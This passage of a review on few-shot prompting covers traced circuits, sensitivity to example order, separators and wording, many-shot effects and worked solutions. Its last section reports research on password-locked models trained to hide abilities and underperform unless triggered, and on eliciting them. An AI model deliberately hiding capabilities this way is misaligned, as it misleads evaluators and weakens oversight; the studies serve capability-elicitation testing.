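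Unlike Gao and Gao's readers, the heads did not favour examples that resembled the query. Replacing their attention keys or queries with those from a different prompt for the same task had almost no effect on accuracy. The difference may come from the tasks. In the foo/bar prompt, only about half of the examples have the right label, so the model has to choose among them, whereas every country–capital pair demonstrates the same relation.

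Bakalova and colleagues traced the task as far as the function-vector heads at the last separator. They did not interpret the MLPs or the individual heads, so their circuit ends before the model combines "capital" with the country in the query and retrieves the city.

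## Few-shot behaviour that no known mechanism explains

Researchers have so far traced circuits only for prompts where examples help and the answer is a word or two. But changing the punctuation mark between examples can halve a model's score, and adding a correct example can lower it. A good account of few-shot prompting would predict such effects. For most of the behaviour below, existing accounts either describe the effect only after it has been measured or don't address it.

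### Order, format and wording

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering examples with the effect of choosing different ones. For each dataset, they built ten sets of examples, put each set in ten different orders and scored every combination on 500 questions. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano. On average, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.97 percentage points across orders and 2.25 across sets of examples. In GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

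The best order for one set of maths problems did no better on another set than a random order. This is less surprising given that each order is defined as a rearrangement of an alphabetical list, so the same order puts quite different problems next to each other in the two datasets.

The circuits do imply that order matters. For example, the readers in Gao and Gao's circuit give more weight to late labels, and ambiguous examples have more influence at the start of a list. But a user can't predict from this which of two orders will work better.

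Format can have a much larger effect. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character that separates one example from the next, trying 30 punctuation marks and other symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Increasing model size did not reduce the gap, which on a test of everyday knowledge was 29.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

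The gap between the best and worst of 30 separators overstates how much the choice of separator usually matters. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so most separators did much better than "?". Naming the separator in the prompt made models more robust and raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

On a dictionary-lookup task, Su and colleagues found that models attended more to the tokens containing the answer when the separator was a good one. This doesn't explain why a particular character makes a bad separator. Function vectors differ between formats, which suggests a possible cause, but testing it would require checking whether the vector is weaker or less accurate after a bad separator than after a good one.

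Some apparent sensitivity to format comes from the scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong if it is in the wrong place. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models that had to answer in different layouts. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether a program could extract an answer from the output.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that the wording of instructions can keep affecting a model's predictions however many examples the prompt contains, when the instructions are wrong and differ from one example to the next. In tests on additions of six to ten digits, sensitivity to wording was low or faded with more examples when the instructions were right or consistently wrong. It persisted, and even grew, when the wrong instructions varied. Tong and colleagues reached much the same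 conclusion with their changing plus signs. The Bayesian theory therefore predicts one effect of wording, but it doesn't explain why two correct and equally clear wordings should produce different scores.

### Which tokens carry the examples

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked which parts of the examples a model reads when it answers. They divided each prompt into three kinds of token: template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:", stopwords and punctuation, and content words. After the model had processed four examples normally, they blocked the test question from attending to one kind of token, but always left the labels visible.

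In five models with 3 to 33 billion parameters, hiding the template tokens lowered average accuracy by 23 to 34 points, while hiding the content words lowered it by less than 4. But deleting the content words from the prompt lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 17.9 points more than hiding them did, so the template and punctuation tokens must have picked up information from the content before the test question attended to them.

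Mechanistic work explains this result comparatively well. Cho and colleagues had found that models summarise each text at the colon after it, which is the kind of token that mattered most in this experiment. But the size of the effect varies. Gemma 3 4B still reached 81.4% with the template tokens hidden, compared with 85.6% with the content hidden, so it must have got most of the information another way.

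Existing accounts explain less about why the template's wording matters. When Bai and colleagues replaced "Article:" and "Answer:" with random strings, the same ones in every example, Llama 7B's score fell from 74.8% to 15.5%, while Llama 33B's fell only from 81.6% to 68.2%. Using new random strings for each example halved Llama 13B's score, from 49.3% to 24.3%. A summary could in principle form at any token after the text, so it's not clear why the smaller model needs a familiar word there.

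### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Models much stronger than the GPT-3 that Reynolds and McDonell tested can also lose accuracy when given examples. On the altered-world puzzles in *Absurd World* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered every question correctly without examples, but its accuracy with examples was between 88% and 98%, depending on the puzzle's rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 89% to 67% on one set of rules.

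Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, produced such losses on purpose with film reviews. They gave models 32 labelled examples and rewrote some, changing the label whenever the meaning changed. For example, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, to "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled negative. Every example was still correctly labelled, and the prompt stated that the task was sentiment analysis.

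With all 32 examples rewritten, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0% on ordinary reviews, and Llama 2 7B from 96.4% to 56.9%. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models hardly changed. Replacing examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" did only mild damage, so the rewritten reviews must have actively misled the models.

Gao and Gao's circuit would not have predicted this drop. The components that read the examples seem to use only the class of each sentence, so if a model correctly classifies "I can't say this film is wonderful" as negative, that example should be as useful as any other negative review. The drop suggests that smaller models also match sentences by their wording, or infer from the prompt that praise usually has its meaning reversed. Qiu and colleagues favour an explanation like the second, in which the examples shift what the model infers about the inputs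 as well as the task, but they call it an abstraction and not a complete mechanism.

Examples can lower a model's score even when they haven't been rewritten. On hard logic problems, Gemma 4 31B scored 87.3% without examples and 85.9% with eight ordinary ones, and Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 73.3% to 71.5%. These losses are small, and Qwen 3.5 27B gained five points from the same kind of prompt.

If researchers understood what makes an example useful, they might be able to recognise a good one from the model's activations. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) tested about 1,000 candidate examples per dataset, each as the only example in a prompt. They compared the model's accuracy with simple statistics of its activations, such as their average size, variance and largest value. The correlation was never stronger than 0.33. On the one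 dataset where they tried choosing examples, they never chose the best one using these statistics. Averages over a whole layer are crude, so the activations may still contain information about which examples are useful, in a form that is harder to find.

### One wrong example among eight

Real prompts may contain mistakes. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies the simplest case, in which one example contradicts all the others. In one task the model had to infer which arithmetic operation the examples used, and in another it had to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did well on both tasks with correct examples and no better than chance without them.

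Making a single example wrong lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt had eight examples and the other seven were correct. In the arithmetic task, when the wrong example caused Qwen3 4B to change a correct answer to an incorrect one, 81% of the incorrect answers followed the operation in that example.

An ideal Bayesian would hardly notice the mistake. Suppose that only addition and multiplication are possible, that they are equally likely beforehand, and that each example follows the true rule with a probability of 0.9. If seven examples show addition and one shows multiplication, the odds are

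$$\frac{p(\text{addition} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{multiplication} \mid \text{prompt})} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{7-1} \approx 531{,}000$$

The theory can explain the result only if we assume that the model treats some examples as far stronger evidence than others. Averaging the example vectors could also give one example too much weight, but the averaging account does not predict which one.

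Jiao and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models using linear probes, which detected both the right and the wrong rule in the early and middle layers. A clear preference for one of them appeared only in late layers. The researchers then identified two groups of attention heads. "Vulnerability heads" attend heavily to certain positions in the list, and their output changes a lot when the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, reduce their support for the right rule.

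Disabling a few of these heads improved accuracy on prompts with a wrong example by at most 11%, and by less than 2% in Qwen3 4B. These are relative figures, so the largest gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to about 56%. Disabling random heads slightly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the chosen heads do contribute to the errors. But the researchers selected those heads by how they reacted to wrong examples, so the result mainly describes the failure rather than explaining it. Disabling the susceptible heads found with invented words also improved accuracy on arithmetic by 3.8% on average, so part of the description carries over to a new task.

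### Dozens and hundreds of examples

Longer context windows allow prompts with hundreds of examples, but more examples do not always improve results. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), performance on open-ended tasks tended to improve as the number of examples rose from 4 to 128. On one classification task, however, Qwen 2.5 7B was the best of the tested models with 4 examples and the worst with 128. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that every model's accuracy rose and then declined as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900.

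For some tasks, adding more examples after the first handful may not help. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.3%, 94.5% and 57.1% on three academic tests with eight examples, and 82.3%, 95.1% and 56.7% with 250 or 400. The longer prompts also led to more answers in the wrong format.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that longer prompts first raised accuracy and then lowered it below its level with no examples, and that extra length alone was enough to cause the fall. But length can't explain every loss. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) found that in three small models that process images and text, the first example caused 86 to 100% of the total drop in accuracy. In other small models the decline was gradual and came with garbled output.

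A decline in performance with more correct examples is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian theory, in which extra evidence should help on average. Gao and Gao's circuit doesn't predict it either. Their formula for attention already fails at eighteen examples, and the nearly fixed attention of each reader would make performance level off rather than fall. The circuit was traced on a dozen short lines, so it gives little indication of what else must go wrong in very long prompts.

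### Worked solutions as examples

For maths problems, an example often includes the steps of the solution as well as the answer. Examples with these steps once helped a great deal, and they still help older models such as Llama 2 7B. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that for newer models such as Qwen 2.5, these examples mainly show how to lay out the answer.

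Common scoring programs could miss correct answers because they took the last number in the output as the answer, while models given no examples often put the answer in a box and then kept writing. After Cheng and colleagues corrected this, models usually did at least as well without examples as with eight worked solutions. Replacing half of the tokens in the solutions with "XXX" made little difference in most cases.

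Reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before answering, can do worse when the prompt includes worked solutions. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models high-quality solutions to problems similar to the test problem. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The models sometimes treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied the example's steps. Removing the examples before the model wrote its final answer restored part of the lost accuracy.

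This result also counts against a literal reading of the gradient-descent theory. Two of the five models had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which also wrote the examples. If reading an example were like another training step, more of the same material should not have caused such large drops.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this finding. With up to 128 worked solutions, reasoning models generally improved, including the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, while the non-reasoning Llama 3.3 70B got worse. Qwen3 14B's score on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128.

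The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with no examples to prompts with one to three, and chose examples that were most similar to the problem being solved. A model could lose accuracy with the first few examples and regain it with many more. Chung and colleagues also found that similar examples worked worse than dissimilar ones on reasoning tasks, although they worked better for sorting bank customers' questions. This may be because problems that look alike, such as two geometry problems, can need different methods.

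Chung and colleagues argue that the models learn procedures from the examples. To test this, they kept each example's problem and answer but replaced every solution with the solution to the first problem.

| Model and solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, matching solutions | 57.6% | 67.0% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, same solution repeated | 57.6% | 65.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, matching solutions | 66.2% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
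| Qwen3 14B, same solution repeated | 67.0% | 70.6% | 3.6 |

Matching solutions helped, but without them the smaller model kept most of its gain and the larger model kept about half. Whatever produces this remaining gain has little to do with learning how to solve each problem.

The effect of example order is also hard to explain. In classification, this effect shrinks as the number of examples grows, but with worked solutions it grew as examples were added. However, arranging the examples so that each led gradually to the next helped GPT-5.2 less when there were more of them. Its geometry score rose from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64 examples, but only from 75.8% to 76.0% with 128.

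Examples might also affect how long a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), extra context without demonstrations shortened models' reasoning by up to 74% and lowered accuracy on olympiad problems by 9 to 15%. But shorter reasoning doesn't always mean lower accuracy, since Qwen3 14B wrote 24% less reasoning with 128 examples than with 16 and was more accurate. No circuit described so far explains how a model writes an answer over hundreds of steps, where each step becomes part of the prompt for the next.

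### Why the mechanistic work stops short

The table compares the prompts on which researchers have traced mechanisms with the conditions in which people use language models. The second column draws partly on CL-bench, a set of tasks by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which a model has to learn from material such as a product manual or the laws of an invented country. In early 2026, ten leading models solved 17.2% of these tasks on average. The tasks show what people expect models to do with a prompt, although they are not few-shot tests.

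| | Traced mechanisms | Deployed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing a label, recalling a capital, continuing a pattern | Applying new rules, following procedures, finding laws in data |
| Parameters | Mostly 1 to 8 billion, at most 70 billion | 685 billion in DeepSeek-R1, trillions in the largest |
| Prompt | Usually up to 20 short examples | 10,400 tokens on average in CL-bench, up to 65,000 |
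| Answer | Usually one token or word | Long reasoning, then an answer that has to meet about 17 criteria in CL-bench |

Size is one obstacle. Another is that models spread a function over many weak attention heads, whose separate effects are easy to miss in a noisier task. Backup heads can also hide the effect of removing another head.

Small models trained on artificial text avoid both problems, since a researcher can inspect every weight and knows exactly what text the model was trained on. But artificial text can lack patterns that are common on the web, such as lists of similar facts, so a mechanism that forms in models trained on one kind of text may not form in models trained on the other.

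Researchers can't look inside closed models. Experiments on their behaviour are also harder to interpret because, as Su and colleagues point out, a company's interface may alter the prompt in undisclosed ways or send it to different models. Outsiders therefore can't find out why "?" was so bad for GPT-4o. Researchers can look inside DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, but Chung and colleagues measured only its accuracy.

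### What a failed few-shot test shows

GPT-4o could evidently answer most MMLU questions, but a tester who separated the examples with "?" would have concluded that it could do little better than guessing, which scores 25%. A low few-shot score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the examples failed to convey the task, that they misled the model, or that the scoring program missed a correct answer. Until researchers understand the mechanism well enough to predict which prompts will fail, testers can rule out the last three explanations only by trying other prompts, including a plain question without examples, and by reading some of the outputs.

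The best score from several prompts is therefore a better estimate of a model's stored knowledge than the score from one prompt, but it is still only a lower bound. The tester should choose the prompt on a separate set of questions, because a prompt can score best on one set by chance.

To find out how much such tests can miss, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in language models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, they trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully restored the hidden ability. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this isn't few-shot prompting, but it shows that a model can perform poorly even when its ability is intact.

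In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on models trained to hide abilities. Prompting methods recovered the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the models that the researchers had made hardest to unlock, so a tester who relied on prompts would have wrongly reported that they lacked it. Ordinary models aren't trained to hide abilities, and the experiments don't show how often prompts miss an ability in those models.
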